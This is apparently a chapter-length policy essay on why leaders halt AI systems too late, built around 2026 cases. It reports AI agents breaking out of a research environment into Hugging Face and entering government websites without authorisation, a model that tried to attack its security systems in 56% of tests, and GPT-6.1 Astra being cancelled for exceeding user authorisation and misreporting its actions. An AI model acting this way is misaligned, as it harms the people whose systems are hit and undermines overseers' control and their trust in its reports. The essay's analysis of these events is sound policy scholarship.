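Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Separate programs called classifiers screened requests and passed any that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or provide infrastructure. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Oren Perez (2026) describes the technology as valuable to such defenders and dangerous in the wrong hands.

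Late in the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received a government order to stop all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and left its other models running.

According to Perez, the government never published the order or its legal basis, and it disclosed no specific security finding. Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable 5's safeguards, which they had described to the company only verbally. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, already known software flaws.

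Anthropic objected that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a jailbreak, and that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to harm. It also argued that no company can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases across the industry. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

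Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the danger small, but its point about other models still matters, because a halt prevents only the harm that would not have happened anyway. In the AI company example, if attackers could have done 90% of the $100 million of damage with another developer's model, the halt would prevent only $10 million of damage, and the harm threshold would rise from 1% to 10%.

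The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the jailbreak in the demonstration. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the company also promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models.

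Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so the halt affected many. But it came only three days after the launch, when few customers could have come to depend on the model, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. Anthropic's statement included no estimate of the money the company would lose.

Omission bias does not explain the order well. The models were already running, so leaving them alone was the default, yet officials acted within days. The halt mostly hurt Anthropic and its customers, whereas officials could expect blame if they knew about a jailbreak and a foreign attacker then used it. That would have given them a low blame threshold, like PG&E's in 2019. But since the government gave no reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether officials were protecting themselves or had seen more alarming evidence than Anthropic had.

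It is just as hard to tell whether the halt was needed. Officials can credit it with the new classifier, but Anthropic might have trained that just as quickly with the model running. The absence of an attack through Fable 5 while it was switched off is consistent with either answer. Independent testers could help answer the question by trying the demonstration on the 12 June version of Fable 5 and on rival models from the same month. If the rivals did as well as Fable 5, the order took little away from attackers.

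The government also asked OpenAI to delay its GPT-5.6 model that month. OpenAI complied under protest and released the model in July. Perez notes that the delay was based on voluntary agreements rather than an order. Refusing probably looked riskier to OpenAI after what had happened to Anthropic, although there is no direct evidence that this was the deciding factor.

### The pause in OpenAI's training

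In July, OpenAI agents undergoing tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped them before it knew where they came from. OpenAI had a second reason for caution by 7 August, when it announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability in Astra, a new model that was not involved in the break-in.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold called Critical. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person's help. OpenAI said it was pausing internal work on its Astra model that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this may have been the first time a leading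 AI company had committed to slowing work on one of its own models because of what the model might do in cyberattacks.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, gave the date that run restarted.

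| Work | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the July break-in | Case by case, with many still paused on 18 August |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | For two weeks after the break-in | At a smaller scale and under stricter controls |
| The largest planned run, for future versions of Astra | On hold on 18 August | 28 August |
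| Some smaller experimental runs | Before September | Still on hold on 1 September |

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the break-in. OpenAI had not publicly named the model, so outsiders cannot judge this halt.

OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. It did estimate that monitoring the models added about 20% to the computing power needed to run them. The delay to Astra is also impossible to measure, because OpenAI had not announced a release date. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The largest run was for Astra's successors, so holding it back did not delay Astra.

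The reaction shows that a pause can count against the company that makes it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented the decision as the first concession in a contest. Anthropic told Axios that its own safeguards prevented misbehaviour that might require such a pause. That may be true, but a company that halts reveals a fault, and a competitor that has the same fault and has not found it looks safer. In the model, this raises A, the blame for halting.

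Competition also rewarded speed. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative. On release day, OpenAI claimed that the model surpassed Anthropic's best, but it limited the first release to businesses so that they could fix weaknesses in their own systems before more people had access.

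In the Hugging Face case, the halt came late, after OpenAI's agents had left a research environment and broken into the company. OpenAI then tightened its research environments, and stricter isolation beforehand might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have stopped it. Because the harm was already visible, the pause needed little defence. The Astra halt came before any known harm, so it is harder to show that the halt was needed.

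The warning about Astra's abilities was right. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical threshold. In one evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers. Astra's ability to do great harm does not mean that it would do any.

OpenAI also tested this with a simulation in which a model given a very hard task could try to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July break-in, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without the usual safeguards, while Astra never did.

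The first result is good evidence that OpenAI needed to change how it ran GPT-5.6 Sol in research. The second could mean that Astra would have behaved well even without the delay, or that it behaved well because OpenAI used those weeks to strengthen its alignment training (training meant to keep a model within its instructions). Running the same test on a copy of Astra saved before the pause would help show which explanation is right.

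A score of zero also leaves room for rare failures. If a model attacked in 3% of such situations, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 100 tests without an attack:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

A company that runs a model millions of times would care about failure rates far below 3%, which would take many more tests to detect. OpenAI also ran these tests on its own product. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the July break-in, so the account of what went wrong does not depend on OpenAI alone.

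### The cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled the launch after internal testing. OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September, according to *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (CBS News) quotes the company's explanation in its headline, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

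Kanchwala reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the new model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations. One measured whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other measured whether it accurately reported what it had done. Failures of either kind matter more when a model works without supervision, which was the ability OpenAI had most expected GPT-6.1 Astra to improve.

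The decision came on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference, an awkward time to cancel a major product. On 29 September the company instead released GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* described as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. Schenck (2026) wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget* that OpenAI was continuing work on its other models while Astra returned to development.

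OpenAI released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later, on 17 November (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). If GPT-6.1 Astra had come out in October, customers would have had an improved Astra two and a half to seven weeks earlier. They could still use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so the halt delayed an improvement but did not take away a service they relied on. The harm was probably modest compared with that of the June withdrawal, and much smaller than that of a California power shutoff.

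OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the new Astra as its model for the hardest projects. On one test of professional work, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Keverenge (2026) reports that some early testers complained of confusing answers and of a model that went round in circles or stopped before finishing. OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. These complaints concern the quality of the model's work, so they do not show whether OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra.

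Several scientists praised the cancellation the next day in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it odd that people were debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, called it "great news" that companies would stop a release when safety tests fell short.

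The academics' praise came within a day, before anyone could know whether the model would have done harm. Voters who backed the first COVID-19 lockdowns responded just as quickly. But academics have little power over OpenAI, and a leader worried about investors or customers may give academics' approval little weight. Much of the news coverage also focused on the model's bad behavior, which people would not have heard about if OpenAI had kept the test results to itself.

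Some scientists who welcomed the decision also objected to how OpenAI had reached it. Barez wanted independent oversight so that such choices would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, called the decision one small step and wanted governments to set enforceable rules. Newman-Griffis also thought that the more AI companies talked about slowing down, the less changed.

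In June, Anthropic had made a related complaint that government officials had acted on evidence the public could not see. OpenAI also acted on such evidence in September. Letting a regulator decide instead of a company would not by itself help outsiders tell a needed halt from a needless one.

Omission bias may have made the September decision easier. A new model stays off the market unless someone releases it, so withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to the default than withdrawing Fable 5 had been. If OpenAI had released the model and it had deleted a customer's files, the company would have caused the loss by acting, and the poor test results would have shown that it had been warned. The blame threshold was lower still because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had endorsed a public call to slow AI development two weeks earlier, which would have made it especially embarrassing to release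 a model that had failed the company's own safety tests.

The evaluations give OpenAI a better case than a leader who halts on a hunch, but Baronchelli pointed out that the published information did not reveal how likely the model was to cause harm. The size of the difference between the models matters, and so does the number of users. If GPT-6 Astra overstepped its instructions in 1 task out of 10,000 and GPT-6.1 Astra did so in 2, a test of 1,000 tasks could not reliably tell them apart. But if customers ran 10 million tasks a day, the newer model would overstep about 1,000 more times daily. Some oversteps would be trivial, such as opening the wrong file, and others might be serious.

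OpenAI could let outsiders run the withheld model in a closed environment and count its failures. That would give much better evidence of what would have happened otherwise than anything available after the Year 2000 repairs or the vaccine suspensions. But Barez warned that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation, and Baronchelli warned that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent do not predict.

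### GPT-2 and the charge that warnings are marketing

OpenAI had withheld a model over safety concerns long before 2026. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly, but did not release the full version because of concerns about malicious uses. It published larger and larger versions over the following months. In August, two researchers from Brown University released their own copy, about the same size as the full model. OpenAI published the full version in November and reported no strong evidence of misuse up to then. Altman has since acknowledged that the fears were misplaced.

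GPT-2 is a clearer test of whether withholding a model prevented harm than any of the 2026 halts, because OpenAI eventually released the model it had withheld. No disaster followed, so the delay probably prevented little. Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, and OpenAI released a different model in place of GPT-6.1 Astra. If nothing goes wrong with either replacement, that will be weak evidence of what the original would have done.

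Concluding that the 2019 decision was foolish would be outcome bias, because nobody then had much experience of how people would use such a program. GPT-2 was a research project that OpenAI was not selling, so the nine-month delay cost the company little money. When a halt does so little harm, even a weak warning can justify it. The delay did hinder other researchers somewhat, because they could not study the full model.

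Critics now cite GPT-2 as an early example of companies using fear to make their products seem powerful. Altman himself has accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, sees a pattern of unsubstantiated claims about how powerful AI products are. According to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender also thinks these warnings distract from harm the companies already cause, such as environmental damage and the exploitation of workers. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that the companies were raising money on a historic scale while issuing these warnings.

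In *Dear AI Companies*, the writer and computer scientist Cal Newport uses the term "doom trolling" for warning about a danger without acting on it. He criticizes a report that Anthropic published in June about AI systems improving themselves. Newport imagines the Ford Motor Company publishing a report about its trucks catching fire, then explaining that it can do nothing because less cautious carmakers exist. His objection has less force against a company that keeps a faulty model off the market, as Baronchelli's carmaker would.

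The charge still fits parts of the August episode, and an investor could have read the whole sequence as good news. Calling Astra the first model at the Critical level is a warning, but it also implies to customers that Astra is more capable than anything OpenAI had made before. OpenAI released the model 16 days after describing its pause, with claims that it came meaningfully close to "artificial general intelligence", the industry's term for a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

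Other facts fit the charge poorly. In June Anthropic insisted that the jailbreak had revealed nothing special and that its rivals' models could do the same. A company that wanted to look frighteningly powerful would say the opposite. A newspaper report made the September cancellation public, and much of the coverage described a product that deceived its makers. OpenAI's claims can also be partly checked, because the maintainers of the software in which OpenAI says Astra found unknown flaws will know whether those flaws were real.

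A warning can also be true even if the company that issues it profits from it. But the charge does affect the incentive to halt. If a halt brings useful publicity, the blame for halting (A in the model) becomes negative, and a leader who cares only about blame would halt even when the probability of disaster was zero. Lost sales would still deter long halts, so such a leader would choose short, well-publicised ones. OpenAI's halts were short, but a sincerely worried company that had fixed the problem would also have resumed work quickly.

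Suspicion can also discourage needed halts, much as it discourages prevention in Gailmard and Patty's model. If people assume that every pause is a publicity stunt, an AI company that pauses for good reasons gets no credit and still loses sales. The company would protect itself better by publishing enough evidence for outsiders to check its reasons than by issuing another warning.

### AI incidents without a stop

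The three halts are a poor sample for judging whether AI companies generally stop too late, because they include only cases in which somebody stopped. Perez collected about 1,400 incidents in which AI had done harm, to see whether anyone had intervened to stop the system. Two language models from different laboratories coded the incidents independently, using rules Perez had fixed in advance. Of the 1,213 incidents kept in the analysis, about 80% (roughly 970) had no stop.

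For incidents in which it had been possible to stop the system but nobody did, the coding also recorded what was missing. When the harm was informational, economic or social, the missing element was mostly the legal or institutional authority to stop the system. When the harm was physical, or the system was an agent that could act by itself, the missing element was mostly the technical means.

This is useful evidence that stopping is often difficult in practice, but the 80% is a share of incidents that all involved harm, so it leaves out any halt that came early enough to prevent harm. Suppose 1,000 AI systems are about to cause harm, and their operators switch off half of them in time. The other 500 cause incidents, and somebody stops 100 of those. A study of the incidents would find no stop in 80% of them, even though 600 of the 1,000 systems were halted, 500 of them before they caused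 any harm. GPT-6.1 Astra would be missing from such data for the same reason.

The coding has limits as well. Two language models can make the same mistake because companies train them on much the same text, and their agreement would then hide the error. Descriptions of incidents also vary in detail, and if a company quietly switched a system off and nobody wrote about it, the coders could not have found the stop. Some harm is also immediate, and switching off a chatbot after it gives somebody dangerous advice may protect the next user but cannot undo what has happened.

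An operator's failure to stop a system does not prove that anyone feared blame. Perez suggests that the operator may have lacked the authority or the technical means to stop it. In other incidents, nobody may have noticed the harm in time, or the operator may have reasonably judged that stopping would do more harm than continuing. Fear of blame could explain some of the remaining cases, but the published categories do not measure it.

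People can also fail to stop a machine when they have the authority and the means. Perez describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and became caught in the steps. Passengers went by for more than 20 minutes, and a few tried to help him, but none pressed the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee finally did, and the man died ten days later. The passengers may not have noticed the button, expected someone else to act, or worried about getting into trouble, and security footage cannot show which of these reasons applied. Finding out why an AI company left a system running would take better evidence, such as internal messages like those that revealed what worried WHO officials in June 2014.

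## What the cases share, where they differ and what follows for AI

Fear of blame slowed some of the leaders in these cases and hurried others. The 2026 AI halts take up three rows of the table because their defaults and downsides differed.

| Case | Default | Who pays for the precaution | Victims people can identify | Evidence of averted harm | Where blame pushed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination experiments | No vaccination | Children whom the vaccine harms | None, since subjects saw only death rates | Stated in the problem | Towards not vaccinating, for some subjects |
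| Disaster preparedness | Little spending | Taxpayers everywhere | People whom a disaster hits | Partial, from later damage in different counties | Weakly towards waiting |
| Year 2000 repairs | Programs run unrepaired | Many separate budgets | Customers of systems that fail | Partial, from places that did little | Towards repairs |
| Ebola alarm, 2014 | No emergency | Countries with the disease | Countries that an alarm would hurt | Almost none | Towards waiting |
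| Vaccine suspensions, 2021 | Vaccination continues | People who miss a dose | Suspected victims of the vaccine | Partial, from counts of clots | Towards halting |
| Power shutoffs, 2019 | Power stays on | Customers | Victims of fires, and most people who lose power | Partial, from damaged lines | Towards halting |
| Fable 5 withdrawal | Model stays available | Anthropic and its users | Anthropic and its users | Possible in closed tests, but not public | Probably towards halting |
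| OpenAI's training pause | Training continues | OpenAI | Hugging Face, after the break-in | Partial, from OpenAI's own tests | Both ways |
| GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation | Model stays unreleased | OpenAI and waiting customers | Users whom the model would harm | Possible in closed tests, but not public | Towards halting |

In every row except the last, the default was to go without the precaution. If omission bias had been decisive, blame should have pushed towards waiting in the other eight cases, but in four of them it pushed towards the precaution. The vaccine suspensions only partly contradict this pattern, because each injection is itself an act.

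### When blame favours delay

In the model, a leader who cares only about blame waits too long when the blame threshold, A/B, is higher than the harm threshold, C/H. Rearranging this gives:

A/C > B/H

The left side is the blame for each dollar that a halt costs, and the right side is the blame for each dollar of damage from continuing. The head of the AI company expects 1 unit of blame for each $1 million of lost sales but only 0.05 units for each $1 million of damage to customers, so the halt brings 20 times as much blame per dollar. PG&E faced the reverse in 2019. Its $106 million penalty for the autumn shutoffs was about 4 cents for each dollar that the largest shutoff may have cost, while it could expect to pay for most of the damage from a fire.

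A halt brings more blame per dollar when the people who pay for it are few, notice at once and can complain directly to the decision-maker. West African governments could complain directly to WHO, but the cost of the Year 2000 repairs was spread over so many budgets that hardly anyone objected until later. Leaders also get more blame if they halt while their rivals carry on, because they are easy to accuse of panicking.

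A disaster brings more blame per dollar when a court can make the decider pay, when the decider ignored a warning that others can find, or when people have recently seen the same thing happen. All three applied to PG&E by 2019. WHO had plenty of warnings in 2014, but they were in internal messages, and no court was going to make it pay compensation for the deaths.

These conditions fit the cases partly because we drew them from the cases, so a fair test would need new cases. Several of the conditions also tended to occur together, which makes it hard to tell which mattered most. We have direct evidence of what leaders were thinking in only a few places, such as the WHO memos and the Italian official's account of the vaccine decision. Elsewhere, we infer the direction of blame from penalties, lawsuits and public reactions.

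The preparedness paradox is harder to find in the cases than omission bias. It concerns what people think after a precaution, so it should mainly affect the next decision. None of the cases clearly shows this effect. The Ebola alarm comes closest, since it followed criticism of the swine flu alarm, but precautions weren't the reason swine flu was mild.

### Why an AI halt is easy to put off

Together, omission bias and the preparedness paradox suggest that AI leaders will halt too late. Omission bias discourages the first halt, and if that halt works, the preparedness paradox makes the next one harder to defend. This argument holds only if continuing is the default, which is mostly true of AI, and if a dollar lost to a halt brings more blame than a dollar lost to a disaster, which is much less certain.

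Once a company has bought the chips and scheduled its next training run, the run will start unless somebody intervenes, just as a running service will continue by default. Somebody has to launch a model to release it, but a company can still use a model that it keeps from the public. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, summarises an Axios report from November that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most capable internal models were safe to release. They were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, or to train them at all. Internal use can also be dangerous. The July break-in at Hugging Face came from a research environment, and outsiders are less likely to notice a danger inside a company than a faulty product.

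Most of the losses from an AI halt are immediate and fall on people who know what they have lost, including the company's customers, staff and investors. Deaths from delayed cures are a possible exception. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a long halt would kill people by delaying cures, and nobody could say which patients would have lived, as with patients who die waiting for a regulator to approve a drug. A leader who feared only blame would ignore these deaths and so be more inclined to halt too much.

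A leader can also put off a halt one day at a time. Suppose that switching off the AI company's service for a week would fix the fault for good, and that until then the chance of disaster is 0.3% a day. Each day of delay adds $300,000 of expected damage and does nothing to reduce the cost of the repair. But halting today brings 1 unit of blame, while running for one more day brings an expected 0.003 × 5 = 0.015 units. A leader who compares only today's options will wait, and will wait again tomorrow. After 100 days, the chance that the disaster has happened is:

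1 − 0.997¹⁰⁰ ≈ 26%

The expected blame is then about 1.3 units, more than the leader would have got for halting on the first day. Nobody at the company ever had to approve a 26% risk. A leader who looked ahead would halt at once, unless they expected to leave soon. Over 60 days the expected blame is only about 0.8 units, so a leader who planned to leave after two months could still expect less blame by waiting and leaving the fault to a successor.

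### Disasters that leave nobody to assign blame

So far, a worse disaster has meant more blame. That stops being true if the disaster destroys the courts, voters and shareholders who would do the blaming. If q is the chance that they survive it, the expected blame after a disaster is qB, and the blame threshold becomes:

A / (qB)

The next table keeps the cost of the halt at $1 million and the blame for it at 1 unit. The other numbers are invented, and in them blame grows more slowly than damage.

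| Damage | Harm threshold | Blame if anyone can assign it | Chance that anyone can | Blame threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 1% | 5 | 100% | 20% |
| $10 billion | 0.01% | 50 | 100% | 2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.0001% | 200 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Over $100 trillion, with most institutions gone | Below 0.000001% | 500 | 0.1% | None |

As the damage grows, fear of blame at first makes the leader more careful. But in the last row, the expected blame after a disaster is only 0.5 units, so halting brings more blame than continuing even if the disaster is certain. A halt large enough to prevent such a catastrophe would cost far more than $1 million. If it cost $1 trillion and the damage was $100 trillion, the harm threshold would again be 1%, but the blame for halting would also be higher.

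No real leader is indifferent to a catastrophe of that size, because they and their families would be among the victims. Suppose the leader dreads this as much as 100 units of blame. The threshold then falls to 1 / (0.5 + 100), or about 1%. That gives the leader a strong reason to halt, even counting only their own loss.

Competition can weaken even this motive. If the leader thinks a rival will build the same system anyway, halting removes only part of the danger. If it removes 5%, the threshold rises to:

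1 / (0.05 × 100.5) ≈ 20%

A frightened leader may continue because they doubt that stopping alone would save anyone. In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that companies and countries face intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field.

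People can also blame a leader for taking a risk that has not yet led to disaster. Whether that would happen with AI depends on what the public thinks now.

### What the American public wants

In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports these figures from a poll of 2,140 people, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) thought it was too fast. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly less than half thought the same about competing with China.

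Judging by these numbers, a politician who slowed AI down might win votes, which is a serious objection to the idea that a leader who halts AI must expect blame. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and 67% of adults disapproved of how he was handling AI. Some of them probably disapprove of most things he does, so the figure is weak evidence of how many votes he lost by taking that position.

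Wanting AI to develop more slowly is also different from accepting a particular halt. The headline finding of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll, was that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. A question about speed doesn't mention what people would lose, whereas a halt might take away a tool they use every day. Surveys also showed strong support for disaster prevention, yet voters gave presidents no measurable credit for it. Voters who do care about the speed of AI have no obvious party to reward. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

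On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they sided against the industry almost every time. Unlike poll answers, these votes had consequences, and they show that restricting the industry can be popular even when it might cost a town some investment. But according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), opponents were worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution, which are visible harms to neighbours. The votes are therefore weak evidence that people would support switching off a model because of what it might do.

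### Investors, campaign money and China

Voters cannot dismiss the head of an AI company, but investors can put pressure on one. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. According to the Associated Press, it held the largest initial public offering on record in November, and the shares rose 17% on their first day. His call evidently did not frighten investors much. They may have thought that a slowdown would cost the company little or would also hold back rivals, so their enthusiasm doesn't show how they would react to a long halt of Anthropic's main product.

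Politicians who want to regulate AI can expect both opposition and help from the industry. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Leading the Future, a campaign group opposed to strict state rules on AI, was starting with more than $100 million. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. Both groups focus on regulation in general, not halts, but a legislator who voted to let the government halt AI systems could reasonably expect them to take an interest.

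Fear of losing to China may be the strongest political reason to wait. If an American company halted and a Chinese one overtook it, critics would know whom to blame, and the leader could not prove that the halt had prevented anything worse. This raises A in the model. A halt could also increase the actual danger if it shifted development to a less careful country.

The size of this drawback depends on how far ahead American companies are. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Amodei wants to combine safety talks with China with continued limits on its access to advanced chips. China has called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Whether or not that is fair, a country that suspects a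 trick is less likely to slow down too, and American leaders who expect this have less reason to slow down first.

### Amodei's call for a slowdown and what followed

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was the Hugging Face break-in. He worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought an extra year or two to work on safety could greatly reduce the risk.

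He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this even if its rivals did not. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law made agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He added that this "pacing" did not mean halting training or technical progress.

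Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman expected the shift towards safety to have drawbacks, but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence in American companies. He seems to have expected some credit for caution.

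Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, and said it would resume only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. OpenAI had just disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, including by getting into government websites without authorisation. This pause, like the one after the Hugging Face break-in, followed a visible failure. OpenAI also continued to release other models.

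By late November, Anthropic had started working with its outside evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed laws that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, but he also called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That policy makes continuing the default, but Amodei also argues for continuing, on the grounds that AI's benefits are great and that authoritarian states must not build it first. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* likewise called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, while arguing for limits on how capable it becomes relative to people.

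The endorsers therefore accepted some delays and outside scrutiny but stayed in the race. Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, points out that Anthropic was winning. A slowdown that applied to everyone could help the leading company keep its lead. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't, and that trying to lead the field encourages others to race. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but says it also gives Anthropic more power to pull other companies towards safer practices.

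These events partly support the objection that a visible incident can reverse the pressure to wait. The break-in persuaded Amodei, and OpenAI halted some of its work within weeks. PG&E's much larger shutoffs after the Camp Fire are a stronger example, but that fire had killed 85 people. Amodei says the break-in is easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. An incident has to be bad enough to change people's minds and small enough to leave time for a response, and the first serious AI disaster may not be both.

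### Accusations of crying wolf

People now regard some past warnings about AI as mistaken, including OpenAI's worries about GPT-2. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. The companies did not pause, and no catastrophe followed. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei argued that some of the least sensible voices had become the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, that they had called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it, and that a backlash was inevitable.

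His September essay repeated part of this criticism. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 made little sense because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He thought researchers would have a great deal to study by 2026. He may well be right, but this is a convenient position for the head of a company that grew enormously in between. People who signed the 2023 letter could reply that preparing a slowdown takes years, and that the field still lacked the tools for one when its employees asked for them in July 2026.

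It is reasonable to trust people less after they have raised a false alarm. Suppose that there are two kinds of forecaster. When careful ones warn of a disaster, it happens half the time unless somebody prevents it. When alarmists warn of one, it happens 5% of the time. If a forecaster is equally likely to be either, the chance of disaster after their first warning is 27.5%. Now suppose that nobody takes any precaution and nothing happens, three times in a row. The probability that the forecaster is careful falls to:

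0.5³ / (0.5³ + 0.95³) ≈ 13%

The chance of disaster after a fourth warning is then about 11%. The forecaster deserves less than half the trust they had at first, but 11% is still far above the AI company's harm threshold of 1%, so ignoring the warning completely would be a mistake.

The calculation assumes that nobody acted on the earlier warnings. The preparedness paradox misleads people when that assumption is false. If each warning had led to a precaution that would have prevented any disaster, calm would have been certain whichever kind of forecaster had given the warning. The calm would then be no evidence about the forecaster, and the chance of disaster after a fourth warning would still be 27.5%. The calm after 2023 is fair evidence against anyone who predicted an immediate catastrophe, because the companies did not pause. It is weaker evidence against people who warned about later,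 more capable systems.

Amodei's warning will soon be open to the same accusation, because the six to twelve months he gave end between March and September 2027. If no group of agents has taken over the internet by then, some people will call him an alarmist, and others will credit the evaluators, the pauses and the better safeguards. The slowdown has been partial, so neither side will easily prove its case.

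### The dangers of drastic restrictions

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to drastic restrictions on AI for reasons unrelated to blame. They see AI as a "normal technology", more like electricity than a new species, and expect its effects to spread over decades. If they are right, measures designed to contain a superintelligence could make the world less safe.

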